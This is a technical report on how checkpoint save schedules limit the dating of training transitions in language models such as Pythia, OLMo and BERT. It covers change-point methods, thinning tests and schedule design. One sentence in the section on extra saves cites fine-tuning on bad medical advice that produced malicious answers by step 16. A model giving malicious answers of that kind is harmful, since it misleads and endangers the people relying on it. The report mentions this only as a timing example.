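Change-point methods search the whole series of scores for the point that splits it into the two most different parts. Their results can depend heavily on the save schedule. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) unintentionally illustrates this. Manna, Snyder and Tabor trained a small language model of Meta's OPT design on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP, a set of 67 grammar tests, each with 1,000 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For each test, they tracked the gap between the two kinds of sentence in surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability. They saved checkpoints at irregular intervals from step 100 to step 30,800, closer together early in training.

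One of their two methods is a form of CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For each checkpoint t out of T, it calculates

CUSUM_t = | average gap over checkpoints t + 1 to T − average gap over checkpoints 1 to t |

and takes the t with the largest value. The averages count every checkpoint equally, however many steps of training it represents. To see why this matters, imagine a score that grows perfectly steadily, so that it simply equals the step number. There is no change point to find. With evenly spaced checkpoints, CUSUM_t comes out the same for every t, so noise would decide the date. With checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the four possible splits give 6.5, 7.8, 9.7 and 12.3, and the method puts the "change" at the last possible place.

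Noise also causes the most error near the ends of the series, because an average over one or two checkpoints is unreliable. The usual form of the statistic multiplies the difference by √(t(T − t)/T), which shrinks it near the ends. Manna and colleagues leave out that factor, though they exclude a few checkpoints at each edge. Of the 23 tests they list in which the model came to prefer the wrong sentence early, 15 have a CUSUM date of step 350 or step 1,250, the second and third checkpoints they name. Some of those dates may be correct, but the formula would also tend to produce this pattern from noise.

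The other method uses *ruptures*, a software library that splits the series where the distribution of scores changes most. The two methods often disagree by a wide margin. For the test on causative verbs, CUSUM gives step 30,000 and *ruptures* gives step 8,200. For the nine tests on which the model started out wrong and became right later, the average dates are steps 20,367 and 6,994. The methods measure somewhat different things, since the CUSUM date is meant to mark the point where the separation is most pronounced and the first *ruptures* date the point where it begins. Even so, the choice of method greatly changes when the model appears to have learned these rules.

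Every *ruptures* date in the paper's tables is one of five steps: 3,450, 4,900, 6,850, 8,200 or 9,750. This may be because the library, by default, considers only every fifth data point as a possible break. The dates are effectively on a grid with gaps of 1,350 to 1,950 steps. Manna and colleagues propose that much of the model's grammar takes shape around steps 5,000 to 7,000. The *ruptures* averages for the three groups of tests all lie between 6,200 and 7,000, but this is weaker support than it looks because only five dates were possible. Some separate support comes from the sizes of the attention weights, which began to differ between layers at around steps 4,000 to 6,000.

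### Metrics, noise and the time axis

A change can look abrupt partly because of the metric. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, summarize an argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that pass-or-fail scoring can make smooth improvement look like a jump. Suppose a model's chance of getting each token right rises gradually from 50 to 95 per cent. If a test counts an answer as correct only when ten tokens in a row are right, the score rises from 0.1 to 60 per cent, with most of the rise near the end.

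A change can also appear later in pass-or-fail metrics than in other measures. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* compared four measures of induction in one training run. All four changed abruptly at around the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later than the others. Accuracy counts only the model's top choice, so it doesn't change when the right token rises from last of 50,257 candidates to second.

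To check whether pass-or-fail scoring had made the transitions look abrupt, Chen and colleagues replaced their accuracy scores with continuous ones, such as the amount of attention on the correct word. The transitions were still abrupt, which is good evidence that the scoring wasn't the cause. Checkpoint spacing still limits the result, because the continuous scores were also measured only at checkpoints.

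Noise in the test scores can also make the estimated date too early. On a test with 1,000 pairs, a model that guesses at random scores 50 per cent on average, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Suppose a researcher dates a change by the first checkpoint that scores at least two standard errors above chance. Each checkpoint before the change has about a 2 per cent chance of passing by luck. With 40 such checkpoints and independent errors, there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least one passes. Closer spacing increases this risk because it adds checkpoints before the change. Requiring two checkpoints in a row to pass reduces the risk to about 2 per cent. In practice, researchers usually test every checkpoint on the same sentences, so the errors are related and these figures are rough.

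The choice of horizontal axis changes how sudden a transition looks. Pythia's induction window, from step 477 to step 1,907, takes up 1 per cent of a linear axis that runs to step 143,000, and looks like a vertical line. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, the same window takes up about 12 per cent and looks like a slope. But a logarithmic axis makes late changes look more sudden. A score that grows steadily with the number of steps bends sharply upwards towards the right of the plot, and can look as though it began to rise only late in training. For this reason, Hong and Hong looked for abrupt changes on a linear axis. They reported one in the vocabulary of a model with 3.6 million parameters, although the model's loss curve showed nothing similar.

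Step count is an imperfect measure of progress when the learning rate changes during a run. Manna and colleagues list a warm-up of 32,000 steps, which is longer than the training they analysed. The learning rate was therefore still rising at their last checkpoint, and it was about ten times as high at step 30,000 as at step 3,000. A change that looks fast late in that run might look slower if plotted against how far the weights had moved.

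Chen and colleagues tried three such axes: the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point, and the total distance they had travelled. The transitions appeared on all three. They had to estimate the total distance by adding up the straight-line distances between checkpoints, which can only underestimate the length of the true path, probably by more where the checkpoints are further apart.

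### The thinning test

Anyone with an existing set of checkpoints can test how much a result depends on their spacing by dropping every second checkpoint, repeating the whole analysis, and comparing the results. The test can then be repeated with those checkpoints restored and the others dropped. If the date of a change moves by about one of the original spacings, or a claim about which event came first no longer holds, the original result was close to the limit of what the checkpoints could show.

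Removing Pythia's step 512 checkpoint leaves previous-token scores of 0.01 at step 256 and 0.95 at step 1,000 on either side of the 0.5 crossing. Linear interpolation then dates the crossing to step 644 instead of 621, and logarithmic interpolation dates it to step 521 instead of 595. The uncertainty grows by about half, because the gap between the surrounding checkpoints widens from 488 steps to 744. A researcher who looked only at the linear estimates might miss this increase, since they differ by just 23 steps.

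Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, ran a more thorough version. The method breaks down the weight changes between neighbouring checkpoints into "modes", directions in which many weights move together. Honarvar then counted the modes needed to account for 90 per cent of the effect on the model's output. The test used five small transformers, each trained for 100,000 steps on an artificial induction task and saved every 100 steps. Honarvar repeated the analysis with only every second, fifth or tenth checkpoint.

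| Spacing | Average number of modes needed | Overlap of the five leading modes with those at 100-step spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 3.0 | 1 (the reference) |
| 200 steps | 2.2 | 0.850 |
| 500 steps | 2.0 | 0.743 |
| 1,000 steps | 2.0 | 0.527 |

The number of modes barely changed, but the modes themselves changed considerably. An overlap of 1 means the two sets of five modes span the same directions, and 0 means they have no directions in common. The claim that a few modes dominate therefore passes the thinning test in these models, but a claim about what a particular mode does would not. Honarvar draws the same distinction.

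The result was less reassuring for a real language model. Honarvar needed 13 of the 50 available modes to reach 90 per cent with 51 checkpoints of Pythia-70M, and 21 of 100 with 101 checkpoints. The share of modes needed fell from 26 to 21 per cent, but the count rose by more than half, and nothing suggests that it had stopped rising. Anyone quoting a mode count for Pythia-70M would therefore also need to give the number of checkpoints.

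Passing the thinning test doesn't show that the original spacing was fine enough. A 50-step event between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart is usually missing from the full set and from both halves, so all three analyses can give the same wrong result. The test also rejects some sound results, because a change that the full set can barely resolve will disappear when half the checkpoints are removed. It is most useful as an easy way to find claims that are already doubtful at the original spacing.

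### What to report with a date

The bracket is the most important thing to report. If a paper also gives a single date, it should specify whether that date is the midpoint, the first sighting or an interpolated value. Papers should also report the metric and the threshold, or the value of Δ, because these choices alone can move a date by more than 1,000 steps, as the S-shaped example shows. Dates should be in both steps and tokens.

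The number of seeds also matters. A seed sets the random starting weights and usually the order of the data, so runs with different seeds show how much the date varies by chance. Chen and colleagues used three seeds and found their transitions at a consistent point. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* repeated six of its configurations with three seeds each and found little variation. Manna and colleagues list only one seed, so they have no estimate of this variation for their dates. If every run saves at the same steps and the change always falls between the same two checkpoints, extra seeds don't narrow the bracket. The runs will all give the same date, which could still be wrong by up to D/2.

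A complete statement about the previous-token heads would be: "In one run each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the previous-token score first passed 0.5 between steps 512 and 1,000 (1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens)." Also publishing the score at every checkpoint would let readers apply a different threshold or dating rule.

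## Save schedules: powers of two, fixed intervals and growing intervals

The save schedule determines when in training checkpoints are close together, so two runs with the same number of checkpoints can differ greatly in how well they show a given transition.

Saving at powers of two covers a whole run with few checkpoints. A run of 143,000 steps, the length of Pythia's, needs only 18, from step 1 to step 131,072, and doubling the length of the run adds one more. But each gap between checkpoints is as long as all the training before it. Olsson and colleagues used this schedule for their large models, which is why they had so few checkpoints in the induction window.

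### Pythia: powers of two, then every 1,000 steps

Pythia's first release used fixed intervals, without the powers of two. EleutherAI saved 143 checkpoints of each model, one every 2.1 billion tokens. Other public model families offered far fewer; Biderman and colleagues counted 8 per model for BLOOM and 30 for GPT-Neo. But Pythia had no checkpoints from before 2.1 billion tokens. In the later versions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the previous-token heads are almost fully formed by that point. If the original models developed at a similar pace, no checkpoint showed those heads forming.

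EleutherAI released a retrained Pythia suite on April 3, 2023, mainly to make the batch size and learning-rate schedule consistent across models. It also added checkpoints at step 0 and at the powers of two up to 512. The stated purpose was to let people study early training and easily get the random starting weights. The date and steps come from a changelog by Biderman and colleagues, preserved in a user's copy of EleutherAI's code repository. A 2024 copy of the repository's front page on Ecosyste.ms and the Hugging Face model card for *pythia 70m* list the same steps.

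The first Pythia release is still online, but some of its checkpoint labels do not match the actual training step. Three of its models used batches twice as large as the others, trained for 71,500 steps and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps. EleutherAI later renamed those checkpoints to match the other models by token count. The original Pythia-1.4B checkpoint labelled "step1000" therefore comes from step 500, when that model had seen as much text as the others had by step 1,000.

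The early checkpoints added to the current Pythia suite cover less than 1 per cent of training. For the rest of the run, Pythia's checkpoints are evenly spaced.

### Fixed intervals

Even spacing makes sense when nobody knows where the interesting changes will be, because the largest possible error in dating a change is the same throughout the run. The OLMo models follow this pattern, with a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps according to AI2. But a schedule is only useful if the files are available. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), which looked for the components behind several tasks at all 154 Pythia checkpoints, left OLMo out because some of its checkpoints were missing at the time.

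Even spacing works worst at the start of training, especially when batches are large. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested when models start to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". In Pythia, the probabilities began to change before about 100 million tokens, or step 48, and Pythia has seven checkpoints before that point. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the first checkpoint they used after step 0 was at step 1,000, and they note that AI2 released none near the start of the change.

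OLMo 3's first training stage covers 5.9 trillion tokens in about 1.41 million steps, or roughly 4.2 million tokens per step, so step 1,000 comes after about 4.2 billion tokens. If OLMo 3 formed induction heads between 1 and 4 billion tokens, as the smaller Pythia models did, they formed entirely between the first two checkpoints the team used.

Even spacing lets later researchers choose a log-spaced subset of the checkpoints. Shirin Abkenar's team did this with OLMo 3's first stage, mostly using steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 1,024,000 from a much denser set. Researchers can't recover even spacing from a log-spaced set, because it lacks the extra late checkpoints.

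A common compromise is a fixed interval that widens in stages. For example, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues selected checkpoints from Stanford's five small GPT-2 replicas, which were trained from different random seeds. Their selection includes steps 10, 50, 100, 150 and 200 at the start and checkpoints 10,000 steps apart at the end. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) describes a simpler version from earlier work, with checkpoints every 100 steps up to step 1,000 and then every 1,000 steps up to step 100,000, for a total of 109 after step 0.

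Staged schedules are easy to set up, and their round numbers make runs easy to compare, but the spacing changes abruptly. In the two-stage example, the gap just before step 1,000 is about a tenth of the step count, and the next gap is as long as all the training so far. Adding stages makes the jumps smaller. Saving every 10 steps from step 100, every 100 from step 1,000 and every 1,000 from step 10,000 keeps each gap at or below 10 per cent of the step where it begins. Over 143,000 steps, this schedule saves 313 checkpoints after step 100. Twelve of them fall between steps 1,192 and 2,384, which in a Pythia run correspond to the induction window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

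### Combining an even grid with a log-spaced one

A team whose models take up little storage can save checkpoints at both fixed and growing intervals. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes saving every 100 steps over a run of 150,000 and adding a log-spaced grid of 1,000 points, for a total of 2,203 checkpoints. The total is below 2,500 mostly because many of the earliest log-spaced points round to the same whole step.

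The gap at any point is roughly the smaller of the two grids' gaps. Neighbouring points on the log-spaced grid differ by about 1.2 per cent, so that grid is finer until about step 8,400, where 1.2 per cent of the step count reaches 100. After that, the even grid is finer. The log-spaced grid still has around 240 points beyond that step, but they only split gaps that are already 100 steps long, so a team short of storage could drop them without losing much resolution.

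This coverage suits the experiment, in which models learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input. When trained on a medium number of different problems, a model first moves towards a general method and later switches to one that relies on the specific problems it saw in training. More problems make the switch come later, so dense saving in one fixed part of training would not have worked for every run.

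Log-spaced checkpoints matter for analyses that use the logarithm of the step. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated at each checkpoint how freely the weights could shift without changing the loss. It then smoothed the resulting curve and placed stage boundaries where the slope against log training time was close to zero. In a language model with about 3 million parameters, this gave five stages, and the middle three matched the learning of common phrases, then previous-token heads, then induction heads. Measuring the slope this way requires checkpoints all along the log axis, but saving every 100 steps gives only two checkpoints for the doubling from step 100 to step 200, compared with 501 for the doubling from 50,000 to 100,000.

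### Intervals that grow with the step

Chang and colleagues wanted the spacing to change smoothly. They trained five models with 124 million parameters for a million steps each, and followed the predictions for a million individual tokens. Their rule is that the interval between checkpoints grows in a straight line with the step:

s(t) = s0 + (s1 − s0) · t / t1

Here s(t) is the interval at step t, s0 is the interval at the start, and s1 is the interval at the last step, t1. If checkpoints near step t are s(t) steps apart, there are 1/s(t) checkpoints per step there. Adding these up from step 0 to step t gives the number of checkpoints so far, not counting step 0:

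n(t) = ∫ dt / s(t) = t1/(s1 − s0) · ln(1 + (s1 − s0) · t / (s0 · t1))

To find the step of the nth checkpoint, multiply both sides by (s1 − s0)/t1, take the exponential to remove the logarithm, and solve for t:

step(n) = s0 · t1/(s1 − s0) · (exp(n(s1 − s0)/t1) − 1)

Chang and colleagues used s0 = 100, s1 = 25,000 and t1 = 1,000,000. After rounding, the checkpoints fall at steps 101, 205 and so on, up to the 221st at step 981,536, or 222 checkpoints including step 0. The formula rarely gives the exact last step, so the finished model needs a separate save.

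The schedule starts out nearly even and ends up nearly log-spaced. It changes from one to the other around step s0 · t1/(s1 − s0), where the interval has doubled from its starting value. In their runs, this is at about step 4,000. The gaps are close to 100 steps well before that point, and well after it each checkpoint's step number is about 2.5 per cent higher than the one before.

The late gaps are wide, at about 12,600 steps near step 500,000. Around that step, one of the five models had a small temporary rise in loss, and its predictions became less like those of the other four. The checkpoints were close enough to reveal this episode, but they would be a poor basis for studying how it began and ended.

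For a run of Pythia's length, setting t1 = 143,000, s0 = 20 and s1 = 5,200 in the formula gives 153 checkpoints after step 0, the same number as Pythia. Saving the final model would add one more. Fifteen of the 153 fall between steps 1,192 and 2,384, where Pythia has one. But the spacing passes 1,000 steps at around step 27,000 and keeps growing, so only 46 checkpoints cover the remaining four-fifths of the run, where Pythia has 116. The schedule also has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 20, where Pythia has five.

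### When each schedule is best

The choice of save schedule depends on when changes are likely during training and what kind of error matters. The calculation below is original to this report and treats each transition as a single moment.

Let p(t) be the probability density of a transition at step t, and let ρ(t) be the number of checkpoints per step near t. The bracket around a transition at t is then about 1/ρ(t) steps wide, and its average width is

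average bracket = ∫ p(t)/ρ(t) dt, with ∫ ρ(t) dt = N

where N is the number of checkpoints available. Adding a little to the density at step t reduces the average in proportion to p(t)/ρ(t)². If this benefit were larger in one part of training than in another, moving a checkpoint there would improve the schedule. In the best schedule, the benefit is therefore the same everywhere, which means that

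ρ(t) ∝ √p(t)

In the best schedule, the number of checkpoints per step is proportional to the square root of the probability of a transition per step. If a transition is 100 times as likely per step in one stretch as in another, that stretch should have only 10 times as many checkpoints per step.

If a transition is equally likely at every step, p is constant and even spacing is best. But suppose it is equally likely in every doubling of the step count, so that the range from 1,000 to 2,000 is as likely as the range from 10,000 to 20,000. Then p is proportional to 1/t, and the density should be proportional to 1/√t. The number of checkpoints up to step t grows as √t, so the nth one belongs at

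step(n) = t1 · (n/N)²

With 153 checkpoints over 143,000 steps, this puts 6 between steps 1,192 and 2,384.

Log spacing is best for keeping the relative error small, meaning that the bracket is narrow compared with the step at which the change happens. The quantity to minimise is then ∫ p(t)/(t · ρ(t)) dt, and the same argument gives ρ(t) ∝ √(p(t)/t). If p(t) is proportional to 1/t, so is ρ(t), and each saved step is a constant multiple of the previous one.

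The table compares five schedules for a 143,000-step run, each with 153 checkpoints after step 0. The last two columns give the average bracket under the two assumptions about p. In the log-spaced schedule, about 20 of the earliest points round to steps already on the list, so those checkpoints can be used elsewhere.

| Schedule | Checkpoints in steps 1,192 to 2,384 | Gap near step 1,500 | Gap near step 100,000 | Average bracket, every step equally likely | Average bracket, every doubling equally likely |
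|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 935 | 935 | 935 | 935 |
| Pythia | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 480 |
| Steps growing as n² | 6 | about 190 | about 1,600 | about 1,250 | about 310 |
| Growing intervals (20 to 5,200) | 15 | about 75 | about 3,600 | about 2,600 | about 460 |
| Log-spaced | 9 | about 120 | about 7,900 | about 5,600 | about 940 |

The growing-interval schedule has the most checkpoints in the induction window, but on average it dates transitions only slightly better than Pythia's schedule if they are equally likely to fall in each doubling of the step count, and much worse if they are equally likely at every step. By the square-root rule, it would give the narrowest average bracket only if about half of all transitions happened in the first 550 steps and fewer than 2 per cent after step 27,000. The late changes in attention sinks and retrieval heads make that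 distribution hard to believe. Loss spikes near the end of training also ruined Pythia-1B until EleutherAI switched to a different number format.

The better argument for growing intervals is that a researcher can accept a wider bracket around a later change if later changes take longer, as the fourfold pattern for induction heads would imply. Spacing checkpoints in proportion to the step number also requires few of them. Ten checkpoints in every fourfold stretch means saving each one at a step about 15 per cent later than the last, and 52 are enough to do this from step 100 to step 143,000. But a researcher who wants to know which batches of text caused a change has to search every batch in the bracket, so its absolute width matters however late the change comes.

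To detect a temporary change, at least one checkpoint must be saved while it lasts. If the change lasts w steps, closer spacing makes this more likely only until the spacing D falls to w. If p is the probability that a change starts at a given step, checkpoints should go first to the stretch of training where p times w is highest, until D equals w there, and then to the stretch with the next highest value. Even spacing suits loss spikes that can happen at any time and last about equally long.

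Nobody knows p(t) well, partly because the published dates of changes depend on where earlier teams saved checkpoints. Assuming that every doubling is equally likely is a reasonable compromise because it allows for both early and late changes. The n² schedule still works fairly well if that assumption is wrong. If every step is equally likely instead, its average bracket is a third wider than the best possible, compared with nearly three times the best width for the growing-interval schedule and six times for log spacing.

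### The gap where Pythia's two grids meet

Pythia's checkpoint schedule is weakest where it switches from powers of two to fixed 1,000-step intervals. Before step 512, each gap is as long as all the training before it, but no gap exceeds 256 steps. Late in the run, gaps are 1,000 steps long but less than 1 per cent of the step count. The gap between steps 1,000 and 2,000 is both 1,000 steps long and equal to all the training before it, and much of the induction window happens to fall there.

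The remedy is to use a finer log-spaced grid and switch to even spacing later. A grid with growth factor r has a gap of (r − 1) · t after step t, so it reaches a spacing of D at step D/(r − 1). With D = 1,000, that is step 1,000 for r = 2, as in Pythia, and step 10,000 for r = 1.1. Using r = 1.1 from step 512 to step 10,000 takes 31 checkpoints, 22 more than the nine Pythia has from step 1,000 to step 9,000. The induction window would then contain eight checkpoints, and every gap from step 512 onwards would be at most a tenth of the step count. Also saving at Pythia's nine steps would let researchers compare the new run directly with existing Pythia models.

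### Extra saves around planned changes

None of these schedules accounts for the planned changes that training teams often make to the learning rate or the data. A transition is more likely just after such a change, so the square-root rule implies saving extra checkpoints then.

Pythia itself has two examples. Biderman and colleagues set the warm-up to 1 per cent of the run, so the learning rate peaks at step 1,430, inside the induction window. The nearest checkpoints are 430 steps before the peak and 570 steps after it. Anyone studying whether the end of the warm-up affects how induction heads form would want checkpoints much closer to it. The second example is the version of the suite trained on deduplicated text. That text contains only 207 billion tokens, so the models begin a second pass through it at about step 98,700. Biderman's group suggests comparing models just before and just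 after this point, but the closest checkpoints on either side are at steps 98,000 and 99,000.

New training stages should also have closely spaced checkpoints at the start. OLMo 3 has two stages after the first, one for reasoning and one for longer texts, and the step count restarts in each. The earliest checkpoint that Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used from either stage is at step 1,000, which is about a twelfth of the way through the long-text stage's roughly 12,000 steps. For the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2, which is trained further to follow requests, AI2 released checkpoints 60 steps apart. In Park and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on bad medical advice, malicious answers appeared by step 16. A change that fast would be well under way before the first of the OLMo 2 instruction-tuning checkpoints.

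A simple approach is to save the model just before a planned change and then restart the schedule from zero. For a 360-step fine-tuning run, Chang's formula with s0 = 2 and s1 = 20 gives 46 checkpoints after the starting model, eight of them in the first 20 steps.

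## Transitions that coarse checkpoints missed or misdated

Researchers can show that a published date for a change is wrong only by testing the same run at checkpoints closer to the change or by finding a mistake in the step labels, and both are rare. More often, they notice that a change began and ended between two of their checkpoints and say they can't date it. Some then train a new model and save checkpoints more often. The new run can show how such a change unfolds, but it can't strictly correct the date for the old one.

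### Grammar in BERT

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem twice while studying how BERT learns grammar, once with other people's checkpoints and once with their own. During training, some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in one grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. The team measured this specialisation by how often the best head for each relation had the grammatically correct link as its strongest. They tested grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, the set of paired sentences that Manna's group also used.

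In three runs with different seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, or about 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens at 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step. The attention score jumped at the start of this drop, which the team calls the structure onset, and then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy began rising sharply later in the drop, at the capabilities onset.

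The team looked for the same sequence in MultiBERTs, a set of 25 BERT models that other researchers had trained with a similar set-up. Five of these runs had intermediate checkpoints. By step 20,000, the attention score had jumped and levelled off, and BLiMP accuracy seemed to have risen too. Both onsets therefore fell within the first 20,000 steps, and the checkpoints can't show which came first. Chen and colleagues call them "not granular enough" to time the jump. They conclude that MultiBERTs are compatible with their account and probably developed slightly faster than their own models. This conclusion is fair, but the checkpoints would be equally compatible with grammar improving first.

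The order of events matters here because a higher attention score did not go with better grammar across the 25 finished MultiBERTs. The other evidence for a connection between the two is an experiment that penalized attention between grammatically related words throughout training. At step 100,000, the penalized models averaged 67 per cent on BLiMP, against 74 per cent for ordinary ones. The penalty also raised the loss, so general damage could explain the lower score, but that is less likely because models rewarded for this kind of attention had an even higher loss and still scored 74 per cent. The experiment is stronger evidence than the order of the onsets because it doesn't depend on precise dating.

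The second problem was that ordinary models seemed to improve on stretches of text of every length at once, as described earlier. The penalized models, whose improvements came one after another, began to change at about step 6,000. The ordinary models began at about step 20,000, when the team was saving checkpoints less often. Finding out whether their improvements also came in sequence would require repeating an ordinary run and saving checkpoints more often between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The order is still unresolved, and there is no evidence that the published dates are wrong.

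Shifting an intervention in training by a few thousand steps can change its effect. Lifting the penalty at step 3,000 led to a slightly lower loss at step 100,000 than ordinary models had (1.75 against 1.77), while lifting it during the change at around step 6,000 produced the worst models of all. A researcher who knew only that the change happened in the first 20,000 steps would not know when to avoid lifting the penalty.

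### Retraining Pythia-14M

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* found Pythia's public checkpoints too coarse between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The paper studied how training on one piece of text affects a model's predictions on another, and how this influence changes over time. At each checkpoint, its method generated many slightly altered copies of the weights and recorded every copy's loss on each token. If the losses on two tokens rise and fall together across the copies, the model probably predicts both tokens in a similar way.

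In the public Pythia-14M checkpoints, the team looked at tokens that an induction head could predict because the same pair of tokens had appeared earlier in the text. The influence between these tokens began to strengthen at about step 128, kept growing for around 30,000 steps, and then appeared to weaken. The checkpoints showed the general shape of this change, but there are only ten from step 1,000 to step 10,000, where the team wanted to see the transition in detail.

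A new 14-million-parameter model, saved every 100 steps, had 91 checkpoints over the same range. The test used sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. No two sequences shared any tokens, so any link between the repeated halves of two sequences had to come from how the model handled repetition. The influence between repeated halves rose suddenly, peaked and then settled. It stayed low between unrepeated halves, and between a repeated half and an unrepeated one.

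Induction scores were reported earlier as rising just before the influence, which would make sense if the heads cause the shared behaviour. But according to the plot's caption, the two rise together, so their order is less certain than the sudden rise itself. If the scores led by only a checkpoint or two, even 100-step spacing would barely resolve the gap.

The new model was trained on data in a different order and on different hardware, so its checkpoints can't fill the gaps in the public run. The approximate timing probably carries over, since *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* found little variation between seeds in when these heads start to form. There is less reason to expect the same heads to perform the same function in both runs, or one event to precede another by the same small margin. The team also trained only one such model.

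A separate experiment in the same study suggests how precise checkpoint timing might need to be. The researchers trained copies of a 3-million-parameter model with the same starting weights and data order. For 500 steps, at a different point in each copy's training, they quadrupled the loss weight of tokens that induction could predict. Without this treatment, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Applying it from step 4,000 or step 5,000 sped this up, with heads forming as early as step 5,000. Applying it before step 1,500 delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming, and applying it from step 2,000 to step 2,500 made little difference. The effect went from harmful to helpful in about 2,500 steps, during which a 1,000-step schedule would save only two or three checkpoints.

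### The 2-billion-token peak in fit to human reading

A model family may be no use for a study if its checkpoints start too late. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, faced this problem when they studied how well language models predict human reading times. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is harder to predict from what came before. The study measures a model's fit to human readers as

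fit = LL(with surprisal) − LL(without surprisal)

where LL is the log-likelihood of the recorded reading times under a simple statistical model. One version of the statistical model includes the language model's surprisal for each word, and the other leaves it out. A large difference means that the language model finds the same words difficult as people do.

Oh and Schuler had earlier found that this fit improved in all the Pythia models until about 2 billion tokens and then declined, even though the models kept getting better at predicting text. This suggested that 2 billion tokens was itself the critical amount. But Pythia has a checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens, and the nearest ones on either side are at 1.07 and 4.19 billion. If the fit rises to a single peak and then falls, a peak almost anywhere between those two could show up at 2.1 billion. The agreement between Pythia models of different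 sizes is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that they all peak at the same token count.

Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that the turning point came when specialised attention heads formed. They tracked induction heads and the grammatical heads that Chen and colleagues had studied, which required checkpoints from before the heads appeared. They left out BLOOM because they judged, without measuring, that its available checkpoints were "likely after the phase transition". That may not be true of every BLOOM model. Bayazit's group used a BLOOM-1B checkpoint at 550 million tokens, before that model's grammatical accuracy jumped. However, the next checkpoint they used was at 6 billion tokens, and a gap that wide would be of little help in dating a peak.

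Aoyama and Wilcox instead trained several small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes. Each run took about 70 hours on a single graphics card. They saved 30 checkpoints over 10 billion tokens. The first ten were spaced by doubling, from 500,000 tokens to 256 million. The other 20 were 0.5 billion tokens apart, about a quarter of Pythia's usual spacing.

The study needed its early checkpoints to detect the transition. In the one-layer and two-layer models it examined head by head, the transition came at 64 million tokens. With checkpoints only every 0.5 billion tokens, the transition would have ended long before the first one.

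In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, fit to human reading data peaked at about the same time as the specialised heads formed, even though that time varied by three orders of magnitude between models. This held in three of the four reading datasets (the exception was MECO). The turning point at two billion tokens was a reasonable description of the Pythia models, which all had the same batch size, but it didn't generalise to models trained differently.

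The study dated each transition to the first checkpoint at which a score passed a threshold. Where each checkpoint has twice the tokens of the one before, that date can be up to twice the true token count. That error hardly affects a comparison across three orders of magnitude, but it makes it hard to show in any one model that the heads formed before the fit began to fall. Aoyama and Wilcox used interventions to test for cause. Removing individual heads from trained models gave mixed results, while discouraging the heads from forming during training reduced the later decline.

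### Missing starts and wrong labels in the first Pythia release

*Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, tracked how the distribution of weights changed in several Pythia models, using 142 checkpoints per model spaced 1,000 steps apart. The weights start out in a bell-shaped distribution, and during training many of them develop one with a sharper peak and more extreme values. This shift happened within the first few thousand steps in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and just as early in the activations that pass from layer to layer. In the attention weights that determine which tokens each head attends to, it came suddenly at about step 20,000.

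The earliest of these shifts were apparently still under way at the first checkpoint, so the schedule captured part of them, but in only a few checkpoints. It probably did miss the movement of the weights before step 1,000. Conjecture plotted how far the weights had moved from their starting values "at checkpoint 0", but it published the study on February 21, 2023, about six weeks before EleutherAI released step 0 checkpoints. Unless Conjecture recreated the starting weights itself, its "checkpoint 0" was the first saved model, and the plotted distances leave out any earlier movement, including during most of the warm-up.

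The publication date also means that Conjecture used the first Pythia release, in which the step labels of the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models are twice the number of weight updates, as described earlier. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* (2026), an independent note on the suite, reports the same doubling as EleutherAI's changelog and model card.

| Model | Label | Weight updates made | Tokens read |
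|---|---|---|---|
| First release, 1B | step1000 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion |
| First release, 1.4B | step1000 | 500 | 2.1 billion |
| Current release, 1.4B | step1000 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion |

Reading the labels as updates is a proven error, and it can also distort comparisons between model sizes. Suppose a behaviour appears at the label "step2000" in both the old 1B and the old 1.4B model. On a plot against the labels, both models would appear to need the same number of updates, when the larger one needed only half as many. The difference could come from the larger model's size or from its larger batches, and we can't tell which from these two models alone.

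A researcher who knows about the larger batches might make the opposite mistake, multiplying the label 1,000 by 4.2 million tokens and concluding that the old 1.4B model had read 4.2 billion tokens. It had read only 2.1 billion, because it had made 500 updates of 4.2 million tokens each. For these old models, the label gives the right token count only when multiplied by the other models' batch size.

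The mislabelling affects at least two of the sizes Conjecture discusses. Its "125M" and "1.3B" models are the ones EleutherAI renamed 160M and 1.4B in January 2023. Conjecture reports that the attention weights shifted at about step 20,000 in every size it studied, which is about 10,000 updates for the mislabelled models. If the shifts did line up across sizes, they lined up by the amount of training text, at about 42 billion tokens, rather than by the number of updates.

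Conjecture also noticed several other changes around its 20th checkpoint and wondered whether the learning-rate warm-up ended there. In the current suite, the warm-up ends at step 1,430. Unless the first release had a warm-up more than ten times as long, the cause must be something else. It could be the learning rate's later decay or something in the training data, since the models read the same text in the same order.

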